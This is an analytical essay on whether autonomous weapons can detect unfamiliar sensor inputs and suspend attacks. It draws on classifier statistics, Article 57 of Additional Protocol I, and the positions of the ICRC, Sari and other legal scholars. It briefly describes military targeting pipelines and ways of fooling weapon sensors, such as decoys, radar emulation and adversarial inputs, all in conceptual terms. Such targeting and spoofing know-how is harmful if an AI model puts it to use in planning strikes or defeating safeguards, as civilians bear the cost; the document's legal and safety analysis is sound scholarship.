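# How autonomous weapons can recognise unfamiliar inputs and suspend an attack on their own

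## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and what it means to suspend an attack

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service in 1980. In the legal study *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) counts more than twenty other states that have adopted it. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, armed forces have so far mostly used such systems against missiles, radars and warships, in places with few or no civilians. A human operator has usually watched in real time and could intervene. The ICRC warns that the range of targets and locations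 is widening.

The more varied the place, the more often a weapon's sensors will pick up something its designers did not prepare it for. An operator who is watching can call off the strike, but if nobody is watching, only the weapon itself can stop the attack. This raises three questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others. Whether the weapon can detect that its data are unfamiliar is partly a statistical question, whether it can then stop without causing some other harm is an engineering question, and whether stopping satisfies a duty that the law places on people is a legal question.

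### From sensor to strike

There is near agreement on the definition above. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons and the ICRC both use nearly the same words. In June 2026, the chair of the states' expert group on these weapons in Geneva proposed to cover systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operating them. None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence. They depend on a weapon's function, so a crude device can qualify, though there is some disagreement about how crude. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari excludes them because a mine reacts to whatever disturbs it and does not choose a target. A missile fired at a specific radar that an operator has already selected also falls outside the definition, however sophisticated its homing.

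The target profile takes the place of the operator's choice. It is a stored or learned set of sensor features that triggers an engagement when something matches it. A profile might consist of the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, or its speed and direction of travel.

For example, a munition with a camera might circle over farmland, searching for self-propelled howitzers, which are artillery guns on tracked hulls. The engagement has five steps.

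1. **Sense.** The camera turns incoming light into a grid of numbers.
2. **Detect.** Software marks out the patches of the grid that seem to hold an object and discards the rest as background.
3. **Classify.** Software compares each patch with the target profile and produces a score for the match.
4. **Track.** Software links the patches from one frame to the next, so that the system treats them as a single object with a position and a velocity.
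5. **Engage.** If the score passes a level that people fixed before launch, the munition steers into the object and detonates.

Real systems reorder and repeat these steps, and some rely on them less. The Israeli Harpy, which hunts air-defence radars, searches an assigned area for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of known hostile emitters and dives on a match. It breaks off if the radar stops emitting. Sari compares the Harpy with a more demanding, hypothetical design based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. The SPICE-250's software learns in advance what a type of target looks like, then searches for it through an optical sensor. According to the manufacturer, an operator normally assigns each bomb a target. Sari's version would search an area for vehicles in unknown positions, rank what it finds and attack.

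In both designs, people decide which class of object is a lawful target, what its profile is and how sure a match must be, and the machine applies those decisions to individual objects. The designs differ in what the machine matches on. A hostile radar belongs to the target category because of its emission, whereas the learned outline of a howitzer is only a proxy for the property that matters in law. Something else can have the same outline without that property, which causes much of the trouble with unfamiliar inputs.

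The order of the steps also matters. If the detection step discards a family sheltering beside the howitzer as background, no later step receives data about them, so a safeguard attached to the classifier cannot flag them.

### Why a standard classifier has no answer for the unknown

Developers build a learned classifier by showing it labelled examples and adjusting it until its answers agree with the labels. Statisticians treat those examples as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, which describes what kinds of input turn up and how often. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review for safety engineers, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out that developers often assume that the data in training, in testing and in use all come from this one distribution. They call this the closed-world assumption. A test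 score of 98 percent measures accuracy under that assumption, so it carries over to a battlefield only as far as the battlefield resembles the training set.

The ordinary design of a classifier builds the assumption in. Suppose that it knows three classes: howitzer, tank and truck. For each image it computes three raw scores, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and then converts them into proportions with a formula known as the softmax:

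pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

The three results always add up to one, and the system reports the class with the largest result. A combine harvester, which appeared in no training image, has a long unloading pipe that looks somewhat like a gun barrel, so its raw scores might be 4 for howitzer, 1 for tank and 0 for truck. The formula turns these into about 94 percent for howitzer. Because the system has no class for "none of these", it has to label the harvester as one of the three.

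The formula also discards the overall level of the scores, because the percentages depend only on the differences between them. Raw scores of −4, −7 and −8 would mean that the image resembles nothing the classifier knows, with howitzer the least bad match, yet they too give howitzer 94 percent. The percentage therefore measures how much better one known class fits than the others, not whether any of them fits well. As a result, a high threshold for engagement provides less protection than it seems to.

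A fourth class labelled "other" helps a little, but developers have to fill it with examples too, and no collection includes every kind of object that belongs there. A library of stored signatures like the Harpy's has one advantage, which is that it can return no match. But it can also wrongly match an unlisted emitter that resembles a listed one.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs in kind or in conditions from the system's training data. An OOD detector is an added function that scores how unfamiliar an input is and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. "Anomaly" is a broader term for any departure from expected inputs or behaviour, such as a failing sensor or a track that jumps 300 metres between two frames. Usage varies, and Hodge and colleagues instead use OOD as the broader term, which includes anomalies.

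They also distinguish a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers specify it should work, from the training data, which cover only part of that domain. Their example is a traffic-sign reader built for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but may have appeared in too few training images for the system to learn it. The system may also have failed to learn some signs that were in the data, because of how the developers tuned it. A detector that works by comparing new inputs with the training data would classify these signs as familiar, so the system can misread them without the detector flagging a problem.

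### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

"Unfamiliar" covers at least four situations on a battlefield, and a detector that receives only the sensor's picture of the object could detect only some of them, even in principle.

**A known object in new conditions.** Suppose developers train the howitzer profile on summer daylight imagery, and the munition then encounters a howitzer at dusk, under snow or through fog. Statisticians call this covariate shift. In the notation of Hodge and colleagues, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same; a howitzer under snow is still a howitzer. They also list causes such as a blurred camera or a worn sensor mount that has begun to vibrate. A detector could in principle flag all of these cases, because the image itself is different. Whether it should stop the attack is less clear. A suspension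 is a false halt if the system could have handled the input correctly, for example by recognising the howitzer despite the fog.

**An object of no known class.** The combine harvester is an example. This input also differs from the training data, and a detector can use that difference if the sensor records a feature that sets the object apart. A coarse infrared sensor may show a harvester and a howitzer as the same warm rectangle, and software cannot recover a difference that the sensor did not record. When a detector passes such an object as normal, the error is a missed anomaly.

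An object can look familiar while its context changes its legal status. In an example from the ICRC, an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle can be a military objective while it carries them, but it becomes a civilian object again once it stops, and it may look exactly the same. The ICRC makes a similar point about weapons set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, because civilians flee in trucks of the same shape. The nearest statistical idea is what Hodge and colleagues call concept shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same but the probability of a label given the input, p(y|x), changes. A detector that receives only x cannot flag this change, so a weapon can correctly classify an ordinary image as a truck and still carry out an unlawful strike.

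People are a harder case, because a change in their status often does affect what sensors record. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands moves differently from one who is about to fire. But the ICRC argues that the two movements may look alike once sensors have reduced them to data, and that the meaning of a gesture depends on its setting. States disagree on whether a white flag signals surrender or only a wish to talk. A detector might mark the flag as unusual without recognising what it means.

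**The enemy may have altered the input.** The ICRC lists spoofing, hacking, adversarial attack (changes to an input calculated to mislead the software) and countermeasures such as smoke. Smoke and jamming degrade the signal in ways that a detector may well register, and a clumsy forgery can leave traces. But an inflatable howitzer with a heater inside, or a transmitter on the roof of an apartment block that copies the signal of an air-defence radar, is meant to look familiar. The more closely it fits the training distribution, the better it works and the less a detector can find.

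These cases show that an unfamiliar input is a poor guide to whether an attack is lawful. Fog and snow are the easiest for a detector to flag, but they do not make a howitzer a less lawful target. A change of status can make the strike a violation, yet the object may look the same. Designers could widen the input to include the object's surroundings, its recent movements or reports from other sensors, which would make some changes of status detectable. They would then also have to train the system on contexts, which vary far more than vehicles do.

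### The vocabulary of stopping

Military, legal and engineering writers use several words for stopping, and they do not mean the same thing.

To *suspend* an attack is to halt it but leave open the possibility of resuming it, for instance once the fog clears or someone has looked again. To *cancel* it is to give it up. Both terms occur in the law and describe what happens to the attack. *Abort* is the operational term for breaking off an engagement already in progress. It describes the weapon's movement but not the reason for it. The Harpy, for example, aborts automatically when it loses a radar's signal, even though the silent radar may be as lawful a target as before.

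*Deactivation* goes further than suspension by ending the weapon's ability to select and engage any target, whether through a human command or the weapon's own mechanism. A munition that suspends one engagement and keeps circling is still active and may strike something else a minute later. *Self-destruction* blows the weapon up, which could endanger anyone or anything nearby. *Self-neutralisation* makes the weapon inert but leaves it where it is.

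The ICRC wants designs that let a user monitor the weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. Where a design does not allow this, the ICRC calls for self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with self-deactivation as a backup, so that the weapon stops functioning once it no longer serves the user's purpose in launching it. A 1907 convention already required certain sea mines to become harmless when those who laid them lost control of them, and the treaty on cluster munitions exempts some munitions from its ban only if they have self-destruction and self-deactivation features. These mechanisms respond to the passage of time or the loss of control, not to a judgement that a particular object is the wrong target.

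*Self-suspension* is a narrower idea. It means that the weapon halts an engagement because of something in its data, without a human command at that moment. This requires a trigger, such as a flag from an OOD detector, and a fallback state, which is what the weapon does next. A bomb two seconds from the ground has fewer fallback options than a circling munition, which can keep circling until its fuel runs low.

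### What Article 57(2)(b) requires, and when

The legal duty to suspend an attack is set out in Article 57 of the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), which lists the precautions an attacker must take to spare civilians. Paragraph 2(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The ICRC reads this as a duty to do everything feasible, meaning everything practically possible in the circumstances. It also treats the duty as customary law, which binds states that never joined the Protocol.

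Only some of those grounds concern what the object is. Whether harm would be excessive depends on who and what is nearby. A weapon that has correctly identified a howitzer may still have to suspend its attack because a bus of evacuees has stopped beside it, and a detector that examines only the howitzer will miss the bus.

The words "if it becomes apparent" mean that the duty applies once the facts come to light, whether or not anyone foresaw the problem. The duty exists because plans go out of date. According to Sari, the commentary on the 1973 draft explained that those who launch an attack were treated separately because earlier observations may prove partly wrong and circumstances may have changed since the planning. The ICRC therefore concludes that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

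An OOD flag doesn't fit this wording well. The flag indicates a gap in the system's knowledge, because the input is unlike the training data, whereas the wording is about something coming to light about the target. An unfamiliar shape may still be a military target, such as a howitzer in the snow. Anyone who wants a flag to count as a legal reason for stopping has to argue either that doubt is enough or that the flag obliges someone to find out more.

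Sources also disagree about whether an attack is already under way when the system flags an unfamiliar input. The ICRC holds that each engagement by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when a person activates the system. On that view, a munition that does not strike after flagging an input has broken off an attack. Sari records rival views that the attack begins later, when the system identifies a potential target or selects it for the use of force. If the attack begins only at selection, a weapon that rejects a harvester at the classification step has not started an attack, so there is none to suspend.

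The greater difficulty is that Article 57(2)(b) does not say to whom the facts that require suspension must become apparent. Article 57(2)(a), which contains the duty to verify targets, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The omission hardly matters with a crewed aircraft, because what is apparent to the pilot satisfies the rule. If there is no pilot and no operator watching a screen, the facts may exist only as data in the weapon's processor moments before impact. One view is that the machine's registering of the facts can be enough, if people have built and authorised it for that task. Another is that only a human being can find something apparent, so those who send the weapon must either stay able to intervene or restrict its use so tightly that the question cannot arise. A third is that the weapon should hold fire as soon as there is doubt, without waiting for anything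 to become apparent.

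## The view that a weapon may do part of the legal checking and must be able to stop itself

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, the people who plan an attack or decide on it must take every feasible step to verify that its targets are military. An operator who fires a missile at one known radar can do this before launch, but an operator who sends out a weapon to search for howitzers cannot fully do so, because nobody has located the targets yet. Sari argues that the weapon has to finish the checking after launch and that the law allows it to. If he is right, a weapon's ability to stop itself is part of how its users comply with the law, as well as a safety feature.

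### Four elements of verification

Sari divides verification, which Article 57 treats as a single act, into four elements. The attacker must first gather information about the object and its surroundings, and then assess how reliable that information is. The third element is legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the facts make the object a military objective. The fourth is individuation, which means confirming that the weapon is about to strike the same object that the attacker verified.

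The rule expressly mentions only legal characterisation. Sari derives the other three from the meaning of "verify", the drafting history and military practice. According to the commentary on the 1973 draft, for example, an attack was barred if information was lacking about whether a military objective existed or where it was. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual lists reviewing the accuracy and reliability of information as the first feasible precaution.

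NATO's procedure for planned strikes treats the four elements as separate jobs. For example, analysts compile a folder of intelligence on a suspected headquarters. Other staff then check whether the intelligence is accurate and current, without adding to it, which NATO calls quality control. At the validation stage, staff decide whether the headquarters is a lawful target. Because they are judging a folder, and may do so weeks before the strike, the attacking unit must carry out positive identification just before firing, confirming by sight, electronic signals or other means that the object is the validated target. Sari regards this as the military counterpart of individuation, and as the moment when the attacker completes its duty to verify.

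### Why activation is too early

The argument depends on the claim that the duty to verify applies to each particular object, not to a type of object. An attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives must still establish whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari finds support in the case law of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In *Strugar*, a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence on the specific target and found none. A bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeal judges did not accept that the character of whole zones justified the attacks carried out in them. Both cases concern people who shelled towns, so they help to settle how specific verification must be, but not whether a machine may do any of it.

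The duty also continues until the attack begins. The British military manual requires constant review of target lists. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, a target's place on an approved list is not enough to establish that it may be attacked.

An operator who activates a weapon that searches for targets can decide that enemy howitzers are lawful targets, but there is no particular object to verify until the weapon detects something. Sari concludes that the duty to verify targets therefore continues after launch and that the weapon must complete it, whereas the ICRC wants the user to make every legal assessment by the time of activation.

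How much this leaves to the machine depends on the design, which is why Sari compares two.

### The Harpy: matching a signal against a library

The Harpy can be launched without intelligence on where a radar is, so its operators choose only an area and a category of target. It can reportedly search for two and a half hours. In Sari's analysis, people complete the legal characterisation before launch, when they define that category and its library of signatures. The weapon performs the other three elements, in whole or in part. It gathers information by scanning for emissions, assesses reliability by comparing each emission with the library, and individuates the target when it registers one emitter as a match.

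Sari considers this a modest share, for two reasons. First, the emission itself defines the target category, so the weapon applies the operator's characterisation directly. Second, the weapon strikes as soon as it has confirmed the match, so it does not have to keep the identification up to date. The second reason is slightly overstated, because a dive takes time and the Harpy breaks off if the radar goes silent during it, so in effect the identification must hold until impact.

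Sari's division lets us work out how an unfamiliar signal would affect each element, though he does not do this himself. Suppose the Harpy picks up a weather radar that is not in its library. It gathers the information correctly, but the comparison returns no match, so there is no individuation and the munition keeps circling. The same happens with a new type of enemy radar, in which case the attacker misses a target but no civilians are endangered. With most unfamiliar signals, the Harpy therefore holds fire without a separate detector.

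The exception is an unlisted emitter whose signal falls within the tolerance for a listed one. The reliability check then gives the wrong answer, individuation relies on that answer, and no later step corrects the mistake. The automatic abort doesn't help, because it is triggered when the signal stops, and a civilian radar has no reason to stop transmitting. A different error is possible if a neutral neighbour operates the same model of radar as the enemy. The signal would be familiar, and the fault would lie in the part of the checking done by people, who treated the model of radar as proof of who owned it.

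### A weapon modelled on the SPICE-250: matching a learned appearance

The manufacturer of the real SPICE-250 says the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target. The manufacturer also says a later upgrade might let the bomb select a second target automatically. Sari takes this to mean that the user can move the boundary between operator and machine.

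In Sari's hypothetical version, people still define the target categories in advance, here mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, and they also set rules for choosing among several targets. The weapon performs the same three elements of verification as the Harpy, but Sari identifies three differences that give it a larger share of the verification. Each difference creates another way for an unfamiliar input to cause an error, although the examples that follow are not his.

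The first difference is that the weapon matches on a proxy, so its reliability depends on how closely the learned features correspond to the legally relevant ones. In the case of the combine harvester that a classifier scores as 94 percent howitzer, the weapon has a clear image, but its reliability check consists of a score that is high for the wrong reason, so individuation confirms the harvester as a howitzer. This weapon can therefore confidently match an unfamiliar object to a target, whereas the Harpy usually finds no match for an unfamiliar signal.

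Second, time passes between detection and impact, and the weapon relies on tracking to stay on the object it singled out. If a howitzer drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side, the tracker may carry the howitzer's label over to the tractor. The sudden change in appearance is an anomaly even if the training data included both vehicles. For planned attacks on people, the Norwegian manual requires soldiers to identify a person again after losing sight of them. A comparable rule for this weapon would require it to classify the object again after every break in the track, and to hold fire if it could not.

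The third difference concerns learning. Sari warns that if a system adjusted its own profiles or thresholds, it would be hard to tell whether it was still applying people's legal characterisation or making a new one. Unfamiliar inputs would make this worse, because a weapon that updated its howitzer profile in flight could expand the profile to include the harvester, and the next harvester would then count as familiar.

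### Does the law say who must do the checking?

This helps a commander only if Article 57 does not require a human to carry out every step, and Sari cites three other writers on the law of armed conflict who think it does not. Tim McFarland finds no explicit requirement that people, rather than software, complete steps in the targeting process. William Boothby observes that Article 57(2) is phrased in the passive and calls it "agnostic" about whether a human performs the precautions. Marco Sassòli accepts that all the rules address humans, but he thinks planners may be far from the attack in time and place, provided they define its parameters and make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply them.

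Boothby's argument fits paragraph 2(b), which does not specify who must act, better than paragraph 2(a), which does. Sari replies that naming the people who owe a duty does not limit the instruments they may use to fulfil it. He also reads "ceux qui" in the French text as not confined to natural persons. This wording is weak support, because the drafters in the 1970s probably did not have machines in mind when they chose it.

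Sassòli makes the most limited claim, but his conditions have the clearest consequence for unfamiliar inputs. If a munition is set to strike howitzers and its sensor detects something its training did not cover, the munition may lack the information it needs to apply its targeting parameters. On his account, that removes part of the basis for relying on the machine.

Damian Copeland objects that other rules use terms, such as "recognise" and "doubt", that clearly refer to human thought, so a state may conclude that the law reserves the functions they govern to people. His clearest example is the presumption that, in case of doubt, an object normally used for civilian purposes is not a military objective. Sari replies that the presumption sets out what must happen when information is insufficient, not who must apply it. A system that withholds fire when its confidence in a match is below a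 set level treats the object as the presumption requires. Whether people set the right level is then a question about the quality of the system.

It is less certain how widely states share this reading. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, draws on states' submissions in Geneva and a workshop with 27 legal experts. It reports apparent agreement that existing law lets people use autonomous functions to support, inform and implement parts of the judgements that targeting requires. It also reports wide agreement that this permission has limits, partly because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. There is continuing dispute about where those limits are.

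Sari goes beyond that common ground and thinks that people could in some circumstances delegate all four elements, provided that the system can verify targets above the threshold of doubt and that the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. But where people can feasibly do the checking and would do it with more confidence than the machine, he thinks the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal.

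### An earlier version from 2013

Much of this reasoning predates today's learned classifiers. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, wrote *Out of the Loop* (2013) in reply to a Human Rights Watch report that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They argued that the duty to verify requires an attacker to make full use of any sensors that would make identification more reliable. The attacker could not rely on the weapon alone if, for instance, a drone could feasibly go ahead of it and narrow down where the enemy was.

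They also proposed a way for a weapon to measure doubt. Its software would assign values to what the sensors record. A small body, possibly a child's, would lower the probability that a person was a combatant, while firing a weapon would raise it. People would set the level of doubt at which the system refrained from attacking, and might change it by remote link if displaced civilians were reported nearby, for example. Schmitt and Thurnher called such limits "shut-down criteria", conditions under which the weapon either disengages or asks an operator for guidance.

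This scheme can miss unfamiliar inputs. The software adds up only the cues that its designers listed or that it learned from examples, so an object outside all of them may not raise the doubt score. But the paper's general test, which is more demanding than the scheme, is whether a reasonable human attacker with all the information available to the weapon would engage the target. A person shown a clear image of a combine harvester would probably recognise it, and would at least hesitate. To meet that standard, the weapon would have to recognise the harvester too, or stop.

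Schmitt and Thurnher also respond to those who would leave the final check to people, citing a 1994 incident over northern Iraq. The pilots of two American F-15 fighters made a close visual pass of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. The case shows that having a person make the final check does not guarantee a correct identification, though it does not show that a machine would have done better.

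Schmitt and Thurnher hold that people still make the subjective judgements the law requires, chiefly when they program the weapon and when they order it into battle. In their view, the machine's own decisions only enforce limits that people have set, much as soldiers follow rules of engagement. A weapon that halts an attack is therefore giving effect to a judgement that a commander made earlier, and relying on that judgement generally becomes less reasonable as it ages. In Sari's account, by contrast, the machine carries out part of verification itself. A halt can then result from a check that nobody could have made until the object was found, so compliance with the law depends more on the quality of the machine's reliability check.

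### From checking to stopping

An analyst who finds the evidence for a target too weak can ask for more or drop the target. If people delegate this assessment of reliability to a weapon, the weapon must be able to recognise when its information is insufficient. It may be able to collect more data by circling again, but if the data remain inadequate and no operator is available, it must stop the attack.

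Sari comes close to concluding that a weapon that does part of the legal checking must be able to stop itself when its inputs are unfamiliar. He suggests that designers could program a system to disengage whenever its legal obligations exceed its capabilities, but he offers this as one option, alongside giving the system greater abilities or having it return control to a person. His point about withholding fire at low confidence concerns confidence in a match, not data unlike those used in training. The conclusion is an inference from his work and that of Schmitt and Thurnher, none of whom draws it.

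The inference also exposes a weak point in Sari's analysis. He counts matching an object to a profile, at the required level of confidence, as an assessment of reliability, but in NATO's procedure quality control is a separate test of the intelligence behind a proposed target. A classifier's score is more like the proposal than the test, because it only compares the known classes with one another. An OOD detector would come closer to quality control, because it scores the input that the classifier relied on. Sari notes that quality control is harder to automate than other targeting tasks, since assessing the credibility of intelligence usually takes qualitative judgement.

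The claim that a weapon must be able to stop itself also needs qualifying, because verification is an obligation of conduct, not of result. The states that negotiated the Protocol rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their objectives correctly. A single missed anomaly would therefore not prove a violation. That would depend on whether those who launched the weapon had done everything feasible, which includes whether they had good reason to rely on its checks. Schmitt and Thurnher consider it clearly unlawful to launch a weapon with the sensors it uses to tell military from civilian aircraft switched off, if civilian aircraft may be present. By the same reasoning, it would be hard to justify leaving out an anomaly detector that was available and known to work.

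In some places the requirement may not apply. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that even a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants can be lawful against a tank formation in remote desert, or on the high seas far from shipping routes. If nothing civilian can be there, an unfamiliar input is unlikely to be civilian. The case for self-suspension is therefore strongest on farmland, on roads and in towns, where the variety of objects also makes it hardest to train a weapon for everything it will encounter.

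Verifying the target is only part of the legal checking. Once the weapon has selected a howitzer, for example, someone or something still has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians nearby would be excessive. Sari argues that this duty, like verification, arises only after the weapon has selected its target, but he accepts that present AI is not sophisticated enough to make the judgement. The weapon would have to either send its sensor data to a person who could decide, which takes time and needs a working link, or disengage at any sign of harm to civilians.

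## The view that a self-stopping weapon does not replace human judgement

Sari would let a weapon finish the legal checks that its user cannot complete before launch. By contrast, the ICRC holds in its position paper that users must satisfy themselves before launch that every strike will be lawful. In the ICRC's view, if they cannot, they should not launch the weapon, even if it can stop itself.

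### What the user must judge before launch

The ICRC points out that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law of armed conflict works only through the decisions of people. It concludes that those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. It accepts that machines can carry out "certain technical tasks", but says people must judge whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

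The ICRC gives two reasons for its view that an attack begins when the weapon is activated. The first is that nobody has to intervene after activation, so people can only make their assessments beforehand. As an argument against Sari this is circular, because it assumes that only people may make the assessments. The second reason, which does not depend on that assumption, is that under the 1996 protocol on landmines, several of the rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays a mine, not from the moment a vehicle drives over it.

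The user therefore has to assess every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Before launching a Harpy, a commander would have to establish which transmitters might operate in the area during its search and whether any civilian or neutral one could match a signal in its library. The commander would also have to consider who might be near each hostile radar when the Harpy struck, and whether the enemy might move a radar into a village.

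The ICRC says that activating a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike, and if so what, would be an indiscriminate attack. A user who sends out a howitzer-hunting munition without knowing how its classifier responds to an unfamiliar object, such as a combine harvester, would therefore break the law at launch, before the camera has recorded one.

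The ICRC compares the user of an autonomous weapon to a commander using guided bombs, who has to know whether a bomb steers by GPS or by laser to judge whether jamming or smoke will send it astray. The user of an autonomous weapon likewise has to understand how darkness, weather and enemy deception affect its sensors and software. An OOD detector would be part of that software, so the user would also need to know when the detector fails.

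### Why the ability to stop is not enough

According to the ICRC, a user does not fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions merely because a weapon has a self-deactivation mechanism, a sensor-based fuse or some other technical feature that may emerge in future. Self-suspension would be one of these future features.

One reason is that the duty to take precautions continues after launch. Those responsible for an attack must, where feasible, keep their information up to date during it as well as before it. A stopping rule that engineers wrote months earlier is an instruction given in advance, and the ICRC does not accept such an instruction as a sufficient precaution on its own.

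The choice of weapon is also a precaution. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. Suppose an attacker could strike a column of vehicles with either an autonomous munition or a remotely piloted drone, whose operator could call off the strike if a school bus joined the column. If the drone is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians, the attacker may have to use it, even if the munition has an excellent anomaly detector. The same applies if the munition acts too fast for anyone to intervene or makes it impossible to warn civilians.

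The ICRC and Sari largely agree on this point, but disagree about cases in which a human check is not feasible. Sari could then accept a check by the machine, whereas the ICRC holds that the attacker must have restricted the operation so tightly that the advance assessment still holds.

The ICRC treats technical features as legally relevant. It says that if several autonomous weapons are available, the duty of precautions may require the attacker to choose one that people can quickly deactivate. By the same logic, an attacker with two otherwise equal munitions might have to choose the one that can suspend its own attack, although the ICRC does not say so.

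The ICRC argues that it could be unlawful to use an autonomous weapon against soldiers if it cannot recognise when one is clearly surrendering, wounded or unconscious, and hold fire. Depending on the circumstances, this could violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. But adding this ability would not make such weapons acceptable to the ICRC, which wants a ban on all autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people.

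### What the ICRC asks for instead

The ICRC wants a new treaty that would also ban weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It names weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples. Its main worry is software that changes its behaviour after activation, but the wording is broad enough that the ban could cover a weapon whose learned classifier does not change after launch. If it did, a self-stopping function would not exempt the weapon.

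The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons. Each restriction reduces what the user has to foresee:

- **Targets.** The weapon could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because their legal status is less likely to change between launch and strike. They are also easier to tell apart from civilian objects. A merchant ship, for instance, is unlikely to match the profile of a military submarine.
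- **Duration and area.** The shorter the flight and the smaller the area, the fewer changes can overtake the user's assessment.
- **Scale.** The treaty would limit the number of engagements. Under existing law, as the ICRC reads it, the user must weigh each strike's expected harm to civilians against that strike's own military advantage, unless the strikes belong to one concerted attack.
- **Situation.** Users could activate the weapon only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
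- **Supervision.** As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it. Otherwise it must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with self-deactivation as a backup.

Several of these limits resemble existing practice. Armed forces supervise most autonomous weapons, keep many of them fixed in place, and sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians out of the area.

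A munition that searches for howitzers over working farmland would meet the first restriction, because a howitzer is military by nature. It would fail the fourth, however good its detector, because the farmland contains harvesters, tractors and farmers, and the ICRC would keep the munition away from places where civilians or their equipment are present.

A self-stopping function is therefore a backup for when the user's assessment turns out to be wrong, for example because a farmer has driven back into an area that everyone had left. A supervisor might see the farmer and stop the attack. If nobody was supervising, the self-destruction mechanism that the ICRC prescribes would probably not help, because it is meant for a weapon that no longer serves a military purpose, and the munition would still serve one when the farmer appeared.

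Self-suspension would fill this gap, and the ICRC's argument gives no reason to leave it out. But commanders might then relax the other limits, for example by sending the munition over farmland because they expected the detector to flag the harvesters.

### States that reject a technical substitute

States were already divided on this question before the ICRC published its paper. In a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) described two standpoints in the Geneva debate.

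On one view, how far a machine can make the evaluations that the law requires is a technical matter, and if designers can turn the legal criteria into reliable indicators for a given setting, the weapon may apply them there without supervision. The United States and France suggested that designers could support the duty to take precautions by building in features such as fail-safe mechanisms and self-destruction.

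On the second view, the rules call for judgements of value and context that are not suited to automation. The rule on precautions addresses people, so supporters of this view hold that nobody can delegate the evaluation to a weapon or replace it with a preprogrammed fail-safe. The SIPRI report's sources for this view in general are Switzerland, a paper that Venezuela submitted for the Non-Aligned Movement, and a joint commentary by several states.

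Boulanin and colleagues note that the two standpoints may be compatible, because both expect users to foresee whether a weapon could have unlawful effects. Under the first, people are needed to make up for the machine's limitations, so a much better anomaly detector could reduce their role, but under the second, people must keep making the legal judgements however good the detector becomes.

The ICRC uses arguments of both kinds. Its claim that nobody can reduce a person's legal status to numerical values in a target profile is about what software can do, and future software might disprove it. No engineering result could refute its other claim, that the law addresses people. Sari cites writers on each side. Diego Mauri regards the argument from context as ultimately a technological objection, which machine learning may overcome. Sadjad Soltanzadeh argues that it is logically impossible for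 a machine to take over the obligation to respect legal norms, regardless of the information it has.

### A duty of discretion

In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) go further than the ICRC and argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful. They found the existing debate unsatisfying. At one extreme, people saw no reason to ban the weapons if they produced good results under the law of armed conflict, while people at the other extreme would ban them even then.

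Lieblich and Benvenisti propose instead to treat modern warfare as an exercise of executive power by states against individuals. On this view, warfare should be subject to the basic ideas of administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, and above all to the duty to exercise discretion properly. For example, in many legal systems an official who can order the demolition of unsafe houses must consider the particular house, including any reasons for leaving it standing, and may not simply apply a fixed rule. According to Sari, Lieblich and Benvenisti conclude that all autonomous weapons are unlawful because automated systems cannot exercise the discretion that the law of armed conflict requires.

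If this view is right, self-suspension cannot solve the problem. A weapon that halts when a score passes a threshold follows a fixed rule, just as it does when it strikes. It could halt whenever it should without anyone having considered the person it spared.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, it applies administrative law to combat, which Lieblich and Benvenisti present as a new way of looking at the problem, not as settled law. Second, a commander could claim to have exercised discretion when launching the weapon, much as Schmitt and Thurnher hold that the machine only enforces limits people have set. Whether discretion at launch is enough depends on whether it has to concern the individual the attack affects, or can concern a whole class of cases in advance.

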